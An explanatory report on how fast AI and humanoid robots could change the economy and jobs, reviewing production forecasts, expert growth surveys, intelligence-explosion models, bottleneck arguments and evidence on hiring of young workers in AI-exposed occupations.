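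Forecasts for household robots vary widely. The expert panel that gave 2050 for AGI left physical work out of its definition, so that date doesn't apply to robots. When the panel judged scenarios for 2030, even the slowest one included robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists who expected less had no scenario to choose, so their answers are weak evidence about robots. A comment on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* cites the Morgan Stanley analyst Adam Jonas, usually an optimist about AI, who thinks a general-purpose humanoid for household chores will take "about another decade". Users of the forecasting site Metaculus give a 74% chance that before 2030 a company will sell a general-purpose robot for under $20,000 that learns tasks from video (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning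 new tasks...*). Such a robot could still be too slow or clumsy to replace a cleaner.

### Factories and parts

Even perfect software would need robots to do physical work. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. At that rate, they would have made about 39,000 more in the first nine months of 2026. Counterpoint Research counted just over 38,000, as reported in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. But many of these robots entertain visitors or serve researchers, so the trend is weak evidence about demand for robots that do useful work.

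The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into enough force to lift a limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and current world output could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year if nobody else bought any. Le Fil Robotique's *Tesla lance la production du robot Optimus* (2026) reports that Tesla began production of its Optimus humanoid in October and wants to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027. That would be about a million a year, twice as many as current reducer output could supply. Elon Musk warned that production would increase slowly.

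Robots may also arrive at different times in different countries. A new robot factory can take six to nine months to build in China, but usually takes two years or more in the West. Converting a car plant is quicker. Chinese companies shipped more than 97% of the world's humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 (TechNode, *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments*, 2026), so a trade dispute could delay robots in America much more than in China.

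Denain and Rivière also consider what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. These estimates assume that people still run the factories and that robots don't yet help build robots. JPMorgan's forecast is much lower, with American production of 300,000 to 400,000 by 2030 and 1.5 million by 2035 (Gunn, 2026, *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 units by 2030, JPMorgan says*).

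Suppose that world production reaches 3 million a year at the end of 2030 and then doubles every year, as in the industrial explosion. After T more years, factories will have made another

3 × (2^T − 1)/ln 2 million robots

The number of robots passes 7 million, roughly the number of labourers and movers in the United States, in spring 2032, but doesn't pass a billion until late 2038. If production started from 10 million a year, the billionth robot would come less than two years earlier. Billions of people do physical work, so even on this very fast path, most of them would still be doing it about a decade after robots became capable of replacing them. In a rich country that bought most of the early robots, workers would be replaced much sooner.

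### The order people expected

In the 2010s, many researchers expected machines to replace drivers and other manual workers well before most professionals. The best-known estimates came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne in *The Future of Employment* (2013). They asked machine-learning researchers which of 70 occupations computers could take over, then extended the answers to 702 occupations based on the skills each job requires.

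| Occupation | Chance of automation, 2013 estimate | What AI and robots can do in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant cooks | 96% | Fry or grill ingredients that a person has prepared |
| Taxi drivers | 89% | Drive without a human in parts of some cities |
| Heavy-truck drivers | 79% | Drive without a human on a few routes |
| Mathematicians | 5% | Prove theorems that had been open for decades |
| Application developers | 4% | Write most of the code at leading AI companies |
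| Writers | 4% | Write fluent prose on almost any subject |

AI has advanced fastest in work that Frey and Osborne thought safe. They treated creativity, social skill and dexterity as barriers to automation, but creativity has turned out to be a much weaker barrier than dexterity. This doesn't yet prove their 2013 figures wrong. The figures are for whole occupations "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and that period isn't over. Mathematicians and developers also still have jobs.

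AI researchers made the same mistake about their own field. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median forecast was that machines would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022 and do publishable research in mathematics by about 2060. By early 2026, robots still folded most clothes several times more slowly than people.

The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in 1988 that it was easier to make computers match adults on intelligence tests than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Driving falls between office work and manual work in difficulty for computers, because it happens in the physical world but doesn't require the car to touch anything except the road.

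If this order holds, office workers will feel the pressure first, and some of them will look for new jobs in driving and manual trades. The trades may not stay well paid if newcomers crowd into them, as they did into handloom weaving.

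## How much could the economy change within fifteen years?

Most economists expect AI to raise growth a little over the next few decades, but not beyond the range the United States has seen since 1945. Some models of an economy in which AI does nearly all the work imply growth about ten times as fast as today's. After fifteen years, an economy growing at that rate would be far larger than the one most economists expect.

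| Growth a year | Where the rate comes from | Economy after 15 years (now = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Typical official forecast for the late 2020s | 1.3 |
| 2.5% | Median of surveyed economists | 1.4 |
| 3.5% | The same economists, if AI progress is rapid | 1.7 |
| 5.3% | Surveyed AI experts, if AI progress is rapid | 2.2 |
| 30% | Explosive-growth models | 51 |

The 3.5% and 5.3% are forecasts for the late 2040s, so the last column shows what would happen if growth reached those rates now.

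### What economists and forecasters expect

The three middle rates come from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed five groups: 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants estimated how likely AI at the end of 2030 was to best match a slow, a moderate or a rapid scenario. They then forecast the American economy, first without assuming any scenario and then assuming each one in turn.

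| By the end of 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI reviews the literature like a good PhD student but rarely solves hard problems in a new way | AI-run laboratories with human assistants quickly improve existing technology | AI does years of research in months or days |
| Freelance programming | AI can do half of the jobs that take a person a day | Almost all jobs of up to five days | Every job, at least as well as any person |
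| Driving | Cars drive themselves only in some conditions | Anywhere a person can drive on roads | Off-road too, and far more safely than people |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | In any American home, as fast as a person | In any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

The scenarios describe capability, not adoption. A system counts only if it costs no more than a human professional and is about as reliable.

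Economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance on average, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Every group considered the rapid scenario least likely. AI in late 2026 doesn't closely match any one scenario. Its results in mathematics go far beyond the slow scenario, while household robots have barely reached it. Many participants expected a similar split, and when their written answers departed from the scenarios, they mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

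The next table combines the two groups of AI specialists, as Karger and colleagues do.

| Median forecast | Growth a year, 2025–29 | Growth a year, 2045–49 | The same, if rapid | Participation rate, 2050 | The same, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
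| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The median respondent in every group expects growth of about 2.5% a year until 2030, hardly more than the 2.4% of the previous five years. Even in the rapid scenario, economists expect growth to reach only 3.5%. The American economy grew faster between 1951 and 1973, at about 4.1% a year, though its population was also growing faster.

Employment would change more than economic growth. The labour force participation rate was 62% in February 2026, and economists expect it to fall to 55% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall, or about 10 million workers, to AI and the rest to ageing and other trends. Economists expect unemployment of only 6% in that scenario. People who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed, so most of the loss might not show up in the unemployment rate.

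Owners of capital would receive much of the gain. In the rapid scenario, economists expect workers' share of national output to fall from 55% to 45% by 2050. Median household income, adjusted for inflation, would rise from about $81,000 in 2023 to $100,000 in 2050, or 0.8% a year, while the economy more than doubled. British workers' pay also lagged well behind output during the Engels' pause.

The economists were far from certain. For the late 2040s in the rapid scenario, they typically gave a 10% chance of growth below 1% a year and a 10% chance of growth above 7%. Their pooled answers imply about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults will be in the labour force by 2050, which would require tens of millions of people to leave work.

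The survey may have made the forecasts too cautious. Participants saw a graph of past values as they answered, and Karger and colleagues suggest that some may have kept their forecasts too close to those values. The sample of economists was also small, with too many Europeans and too few senior people, although reweighting the answers changed the growth forecasts little. The survey closed in February 2026, before most of this year's advances, but the timing may matter less than one would expect. When members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered the same questions that month, they gave the rapid scenario a higher chance than the earlier participants had, but their economic forecasts were similar.

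Karger and colleagues didn't ask about any year between 2030 and 2050, which is the survey's biggest gap for a fifteen-year question. A straight line between the economists' two forecasts for the rapid scenario would put participation at about 57% in late 2041. But participation could also fall to 50% by 2038 and then partly recover, and both forecasts would still be right. Retirements could absorb much of a slow decline over twenty years, but a drop of nine points in eight years would be far worse than any in the United States since 1945.

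### What the experts disagree about

Tom Cunningham of METR argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic impact mainly because they disagree about how capable it will become. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion.

Karger and colleagues measured how much of the variance in economists' forecasts came from disagreement about how likely rapid progress in AI capability is, and how much came from disagreement about its economic effects. For example, two economists who both give rapid progress a 14% chance disagree about effects if one expects it to bring growth of 3% and the other 6%. In forecasts of growth to 2030, disagreement about effects accounted for 16% of the total variance and disagreement about capability for 0.3%. For the participation rate in 2050, the figures were 40% and 0.2%. Nearly all of the remaining variance came from each economist's own uncertainty.

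If this is right, then to settle their argument the two sides would need evidence on how output and jobs change in firms that adopt AI. Faster progress on benchmarks won't settle it, because they would still expect different results from the same AI.

However, the method understates disagreement about capability. Karger and colleagues had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, and economists disagreed widely about which was more likely. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario less than a 17% chance, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. The scenarios also stop at 2030. Two economists might agree about 2030, but one might expect AGI in 2035 and the other in 2060. Their forecasts for 2050 would then differ because of capability, but the calculation would count the difference as disagreement about effects. Karger and colleagues add that participants may have interpreted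 "rapid" differently.

There is other evidence that experts differ even when they have the same information. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of AGI forecasts for the research organisation RAND, found that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

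### Acemoglu's low estimate

The best-known sceptical figure comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital that go into it. The method is simple:

productivity gain = share of tasks AI takes on × average cost saving on those tasks

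Acemoglu expected AI to take on about 4.6% of the economy's tasks within ten years, weighted by their value, and to cut their cost by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a total productivity gain of a little under 0.7% over the decade. The share of tasks was small because he judged that most of those AI could affect were either worth little or beyond what AI could yet do reliably and profitably.

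Both inputs now look too low because they came from research on GPT-4-generation chatbots, before AI agents could finish software tasks that take a person days. If AI took on 20% of tasks and cut their cost by 30%, the same formula would give 6% over ten years, or about 0.6 points a year. That is close to what computers added to American productivity growth in the late 1990s. These inputs are illustrative, but reaching them would require no breakthrough in robotics or science.

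Later estimates are mostly higher. Karger and colleagues cite Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who put the gain at 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, and an OECD study that estimated 0.4 to 1.3 points for labour productivity in the countries most exposed to AI. But the Penn Wharton Budget Model projected in September 2025 that AI would raise output by only 1.5% by 2035. The surveyed economists are in between. They expect total factor productivity to grow by 1.2% a year until 2030, compared with about 1% recently, and by 1.5% a year in the late 2040s.

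Acemoglu's method also counts only the savings from doing existing tasks more cheaply. It leaves out new drugs, materials or machines that AI might help invent, which could matter far more over fifteen years.

### Why the change could take decades

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a project with his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the economy at about the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies. By "normal" he doesn't mean minor, since he compares AI's eventual effects to those of the Industrial Revolution. He divides the path to those effects into four stages, which in the case of software look like this:

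1. **Methods.** Researchers train models that write better code.
2. **Products.** Companies turn the models into coding agents that programmers can use.
3. **Early adoption.** Programmers try the agents and find out which ways of working are safe.
4. **Adaptation.** Firms reorganise around them. A company might have agents write its own software, for example, instead of buying a package that thousands of others use.

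Each stage has its own maximum speed. A new model can improve the first stage within a day, but a hospital that wants to use it still has to connect it to patient records, give it doctors' unwritten knowledge, and satisfy regulators. In his July 2026 talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that adaptation takes decades and had not really started even among software firms. His main precedent is the forty years that factories took to reorganise around electric motors.

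Narayanan also has newer evidence about reliability. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always complete the same 70% of tasks, which a firm could then safely give it. Or it might fail at random on any task three times in ten, so a person would have to check everything. Standard benchmarks give both agents the same score. His team measured consistency and other aspects of reliability in models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically in that time, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

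Narayanan estimates that coding is only about a third of a software engineer's work, which further limits the gains from automating it. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility when it fails. If agents made coding instantaneous and changed nothing else, engineers would finish projects 1.5 times as fast.

*Lab vs. Life*, an outside assessment of the argument, contrasts learning on a computer with learning in the world. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars have taken about twenty years to develop because the company has to test each stage on real roads. If most of the economy is more like driving than chess, better models will speed it up only gradually.

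Narayanan says the argument holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. But he doesn't think self-improvement alone would be enough. He expects it to help make models faster, because AI can check a model's speed for itself, but nobody has a good test of creativity for it to practise on. Even a far more intelligent system would have to wait years for the results of clinical trials. He predicts that AI will transform the economy over a couple of decades, whichever company reaches a given milestone first.

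The factory precedent is weaker than it looks. The forty-year delay arose partly because old factory buildings were still sound and labour was cheap, but an office can use AI agents without replacing its building. AI is also spreading through firms faster than electric motors did, although few firms seem to have reorganised around it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to the reasoning itself, arguing that AI's effects may be gradual at first even if it is a different kind of technology from its predecessors. Unlike steam engines, AI can help design its successors. Four months after Narayanan's talk, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This makes the exception harder to dismiss, though it isn't yet the discontinuity he has in mind.

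### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) make a case that change could be much faster. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. To illustrate this, they imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 compressed into one decade, which would leave only about 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb.

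Their argument depends on how much research the world does. They use a standard equation from growth economics:

g = αS^0.75 / A^2.4

Here g is the growth rate of technology, S is total research effort, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 68% faster, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The 2.4 means that new ideas get harder to find, so each time the level of technology doubles, the same researchers make progress at only a fifth of the earlier rate.

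Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. Under this equation, that produces long-run technological growth of 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. For technology to advance ten times as fast, research effort must first jump 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. It must then grow by 40% a year, or another 29-fold over ten years, to make up for ideas getting harder to find. A century of progress in a decade therefore requires roughly 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade (21.5 × 29 ≈ 620).

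That is impossible with human researchers, but research effort by AI could grow much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available for running models was growing 2.5-fold. At those rates, companies could run 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before. In their conservative case, growth slows to fivefold a year once AI matches the combined effort of all human researchers. Research effort still grows nearly ten-million-fold over the following decade, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress under the equation.

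The argument is weakest where it assumes that thinking can replace everything else in research. Laboratories also need equipment, and some experiments, such as drug trials, can't be rushed. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while medicine lagged. They also expect AI to design far better experiments and to replace some experiments with simulations.

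In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse test a harsher assumption, that extra researchers become almost useless once there are enough of them. Ten million times as much research effort then makes progress about 13 times as fast as normal. But effort reaches that level only at the end of the decade. If it grows at a steady percentage rate until then, progress averages about seven times the normal pace, which gives 70 years of progress in ten. They left the growing difficulty of finding ideas out of this version, and they concede that including it makes the case less clear.

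A century of technological progress in a decade doesn't necessarily bring a century of economic growth in the same decade, because firms also have to adopt the technology. At 1.25% a year, a century of progress would raise productivity about 3.5-fold. If firms adopted all of it within the decade, productivity would grow by 13% a year, but they probably wouldn't adopt it that fast, for the reasons Narayanan gives. Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario includes AI that does years of research in days or months, and the economists still expected growth of only 3.5% a year.

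### When AI automates both production and research

MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case has no feedback, because nothing that the AI researchers discover makes more research possible. Now suppose that research effort rises in step with technology, since better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Replacing S with A in their equation, and writing λ and β for the two exponents, gives the feedback loop:

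g = αA^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If λ exceeds β by 1, for example, the first three doublings of A might take four years, two years and one year. Progress slows down if λ is smaller than β. At the values for the whole economy, λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, each doubling would take about three times as long as the last.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give the photocopier as an example of a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself. The first successful office copier, in 1959, saved its own engineers some time, which helped them design the next model. Software research may be able to sustain such a loop. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that doubling research effort usually more than doubles the performance or efficiency of software, which would make λ larger than β. They still put the chance of accelerating progress at only about one half. Grace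 and colleagues asked AI researchers whether such a loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and the median answer was also about an even chance.

According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the loop also can't keep speeding up progress if models get smarter but no cheaper to run, because the number of AI systems doing research stays the same. And if some research tasks still need people, those tasks take up a growing share of the effort until they limit how fast research can go.

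Growth could become explosive more easily if machines also did the physical work. The supply of human researchers depends on births and schooling, but factories can build more chips and robots, which can then build more factories and do more research. Research effort would then keep compounding even as ideas got harder to find. This reasoning underlies the models, reviewed by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek in 2023, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. The industrial explosion that Davidson, Hadshar and Binder describe is the physical part of this feedback loop.

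None of the groups that Karger and colleagues surveyed expects annual growth close to the 30% that such models can produce. Even Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who set out the arguments for explosive growth, gave it only about a 50% chance by 2100, assuming someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

### The tasks that AI can't do

The main objection to these models is that output depends on the slowest essential task. Suppose a workshop makes 100 chairs a week, with 50 people cutting wood and 50 assembling the chairs. Then a machine starts cutting the wood for free. If all 50 cutters become assemblers, the workshop can make 200 chairs, but no more until someone automates assembly as well. So making half of all tasks free can at most double output. If none of the cutters can learn to assemble, output stays at 100 and half the workers have nothing to do.

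If a share f of all work becomes free, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − f), the same limit as for speeding up a research project. The table shows this rise spread over fifteen years.

| Share of work that becomes free | Most that output can grow | Growth a year over 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4.7% |
| 75% | 4 times | 9.7% |
| 90% | 10 times | 17% |
| 99% | 100 times | 36% |

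Economists call the remaining tasks "weak links". Models of weak links are known as "O-ring" models, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 (*The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity*, 2025). *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports that Jones and Tonetti applied the idea to an economy in which AI automates both research and the production of goods. They found that weak links slow growth when one task is a poor substitute for another. For example, cutting more wood does little to make up for a lack of assembly.

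It is still unclear which tasks are the weak links. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that they include some physical work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the last one will be verification, meaning human checks on what AI has done, and argues that even 1% of essential oversight would prevent unlimited growth. That is true, but the last row of the table shows that an economy could grow a hundredfold before that 1% stopped it, so the limit offers little reassurance over fifteen years.

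The workshop example can also make bottlenecks look stricter than they are. Customers can switch to products that need less of the scarce work, and engineers can redesign a product to avoid a particular task. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites another 2026 model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads from task to task quickly enough.

Physical work is the most likely bottleneck over the next fifteen years. In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that jobs people can do entirely from home account for 46% of American wages. If AI did all of that work for free by 2041, and everyone who had done it moved into the remaining jobs, output could rise to at most 1.85 times today's level. That would add about 4 percentage points a year to ordinary growth of around 2%, for a total of about 6%. The AI experts' forecast of 5.3% growth under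 rapid progress is just below that total, and the economists' 3.5% is well below it. Growth of 30% a year would require robots to do most physical work as well, and even on a very fast path there would be fewer than a billion robots until the late 2030s.

That ceiling doesn't include inventions that make the remaining workers more productive. If AI researchers designed better tools for builders, nurses and cooks, output could rise further without robots replacing any of them, although the tools would still have to be tested, manufactured and adopted.

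## Have job losses begun, and how fast could they grow?

AI has not yet caused large job losses in the United States. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, and most studies find little or no fall in total employment, even in occupations where AI can help with many tasks. But employers are hiring fewer workers in their early twenties in those occupations, and economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

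### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how far a language model could do or speed up their tasks, and divided them into five groups. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group.

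Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10% in the other three. The two exposed groups therefore had 19% fewer young workers than they would have had if they had grown as fast as the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Earlier versions of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used a different measure, which adjusted for changes affecting a whole firm. The first version reported a relative decline of 13%, and the November 2025 revision reported 16%. On the new measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, and it widened by four percentage points over the next eleven months. At that pace it would reach 30% around the end of 2028.

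The gap is hard to see in national totals because the affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 held about 7% of the jobs in ADP's data in 2022, and 57% of those jobs were in the two most exposed groups. The missing jobs amount to a little under 1% of all jobs in the sample. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall.

Employers have mostly reduced hiring and kept their existing staff. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave or lose their jobs has fallen at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed ones, but hiring has fallen more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California of more layoffs among exposed graduates, so the pattern may not hold everywhere.

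The losses were also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work. This is the study's strongest sign that AI is involved, since there is no obvious reason a general hiring slump would produce the same pattern.

### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, but education may explain part of this gap. It halved to 9 points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points, give or take 11, so it could be zero. But these adjustments may remove some of AI's real effect. Language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn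 from textbooks, so AI may have hurt employment in graduate jobs in particular.

The timing also gives some reason to doubt that AI caused the fall in hiring. *What is really happening to jobs*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), cites two papers which found that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT's release. The US central bank had started raising interest rates in March 2022, and many technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, with the broadest set of adjustments the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and other causes probably explain the earlier fall. A decline that started in 2024 would be easier to attribute to AI, because the models of 2022 could do little office work.

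National surveys show a smaller decline. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found that young workers' employment share in the occupations most exposed to AI fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, conclude that AI can have had only a slight effect on overall unemployment.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in AI-exposed occupations. That is good evidence that something besides AI is hurting young workers, but it doesn't explain why those in exposed occupations did worse than others their age.

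The most serious challenge comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They compared changes in pay and hours between workers who had adopted chatbots and similar workers who hadn't, and did the same for workplaces. The average effect was close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2%.

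Chatbots had already changed how people worked. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained staff to use them, 28% of workers used one daily and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day. But 85% of users spent at least some of the saved time on other tasks, which helps explain why their hours didn't fall.

Humlum and Vestergaard also found that young workers' employment had declined in AI-exposed occupations in Denmark, as it had in the United States. But the decline was no greater at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, where it should have been greatest if AI were directly replacing junior staff.

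Revelio Labs, a company that analyses online career profiles and job adverts, argues in its *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) that employers are hiring fewer juniors because of what they expect AI to do, whether or not they use it yet. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would miss this effect, because both would cut back. It would also miss jobs lost at a call centre that uses no AI but loses a client to a chatbot. But Revelio Labs' explanation could fit a fall in hiring at any firm, so to test it, researchers would need to know what each employer expected before it cut back.

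Revelio's own figures are mixed. Esposito and Zhang report that by August 2026 the employment gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 20% for the youngest workers and 7% for all workers. But firms that had adopted AI had grown 27% more than the others since October 2022. Their senior staff grew by 31% and their junior staff by only 6%. These firms were already growing faster before they adopted AI, so the comparison doesn't show that AI led them to hire more.

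Job adverts are a less reliable guide. In the Revelio Labs tracker, adverts for the occupations most exposed to AI were 40% behind those for the least exposed in July, but the gap had narrowed to 29% by September. Employment can hardly have changed that much in two months.

AI probably explains some of the young workers' gap since 2024, but the evidence doesn't show how much. The Danish result is strong evidence against large effects from chatbots in their first two years. Its data end before agents could do much office work, so it can't show whether agents are affecting jobs now.

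### Unemployment and layoffs now

The latest jobs report was weak, but it has no clear link to AI. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the number of jobs fell by 6,000, when analysts had expected a rise of about 90,000. Unemployment fell by a tenth of a percentage point to 4% because some 178,000 people left the labour force. About a million have left over the past year. If they had all stayed and been counted as unemployed, the rate would be about 4.6%. Retirement and lower immigration also shrink the labour force, so AI may have driven out few of these people.

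Economists read the same report very differently. Rainey quotes Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who called it "awesomely strong" because most people who want work already have it. Yet hourly pay rose only 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, and one would expect pay to rise faster if employers were competing hard for scarce workers.

Unemployment has not risen faster in the occupations most exposed to AI. Between 2022 and early 2026, the rate rose by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth, according to SIEPR. Unemployment among recent graduates rose more, by 1.6 points in three years to 5.6%.

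Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports official figures showing that employment in 18 occupations the Bureau of Labor Statistics considers exposed to AI fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while overall employment rose by 0.8%. These occupations had about 10 million jobs in total, and would have had about 100,000 more if they had kept pace with overall employment. At 0.2% a year, though, they would take about 350 years to shrink by half.

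Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (*Goldman crunches the layoff math*, Fortune, December). The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which records the reasons companies give for job cuts, had counted about 72,000 by the end of 2025. If the two counts are comparable, companies attributed nearly 14,000 layoffs a month to AI in 2026, about three times as many as in 2025. That is still below 1% of the roughly 1.7 million people American employers lay off or dismiss each month.

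These counts could be too high or too low. SIEPR notes that some companies seem to be cutting jobs to pay for AI investment or because they overhired during the pandemic, and investors may prefer to hear that AI made the staff unnecessary. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, has accused companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs. But a count of layoffs also leaves out jobs that employers never filled, which account for most of the change in the payroll evidence.

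### Why slow displacement looks like none

If AI lets a firm make its product with 5% less human work, the firm has to sell about 5.3% more to keep all its staff busy. It can save labour straight away, but it needs time to find customers. New products take even longer to provide many jobs, because somebody has to develop them first. Esposito and Zhang built a model of the economy around these delays.

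In Esposito and Zhang's model, a firm gives a task to AI when the computing, checking and correcting cost less than paying a person. Sales of existing products adjust gradually, and would take about three and a half years to get halfway to a fixed target. New products can start at the right size once someone has developed them. Esposito and Zhang then made AI computing 50% more efficient in the model and new projects easier to start, and calculated how the hours of work that employers pay for would change.

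| Time over which AI efficiency rises | Largest fall in paid hours | Years until hours recover |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 4.58% | 3 |
| 2 years | 1.09% | 4 |
| 5 years | 0.40% | 6 |
| 7 years | 0.23% | 7 |
| 10 years | 0.07% | 7 |

The efficiency gain is the same in every row, but hours fall twenty times as much when the gain comes suddenly as when it takes seven years. In the sudden case, existing products immediately take 4.75% fewer hours, and developing new products adds back only 0.17%. In the slow case, sales and new products have time to grow while AI takes over the tasks. If existing products could expand instantly, even a sudden gain would cut hours by only 0.07%.

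The United States has about 160 million payroll jobs. If the whole fall came from job losses rather than shorter hours, the sudden gain would eliminate about 7 million jobs. The same gain spread over seven years would eliminate about 370,000 before employment recovered.

Esposito and Zhang think AI has been spreading at close to the seven-year pace. At that pace, the fall in jobs would be almost impossible to detect, because losing 370,000 jobs over nearly four years means losing about 8,000 a month. The government cut 78,000 jobs from its earlier estimates for September and October alone, as reported in PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

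Comparing industries doesn't settle whether AI has begun to reduce employment. Esposito and Zhang examined 72 industries from late 2022 to early 2026, using official counts of jobs gained and lost. Industries with exposure to AI one standard deviation above average had 0.85% less employment growth than similar industries with average exposure. The margin of error was about two points either way, so the result is consistent with a small loss, no effect or a small gain. However, the lack of evidence of a large drop does rule out the sudden case.

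Official statistics could also exaggerate a slow decline. They record job cuts at existing firms promptly, but new work often starts with founders or contractors who aren't on any payroll. If that work takes one to three years on average to appear in the figures, the true fall of 0.23% would look like 0.6% to 1%.

The model is more useful for explaining why payroll data are inconclusive than for predicting how many jobs AI will eliminate. It assumes a single 50% improvement in efficiency, but AI has improved far more than that in recent years and is still improving. It also treats all paid work as identical, so a clerk can move straight into whatever work a new product requires. Hours recover in the model partly because people want to work more at the new wages. If rising incomes make them value leisure more than Esposito and Zhang assume, hours are still about 0.5% lower after fifteen years.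 Both economists are affiliated with micro1, a company that supplies human experts to train AI, so they have some stake in the view that AI creates new work.

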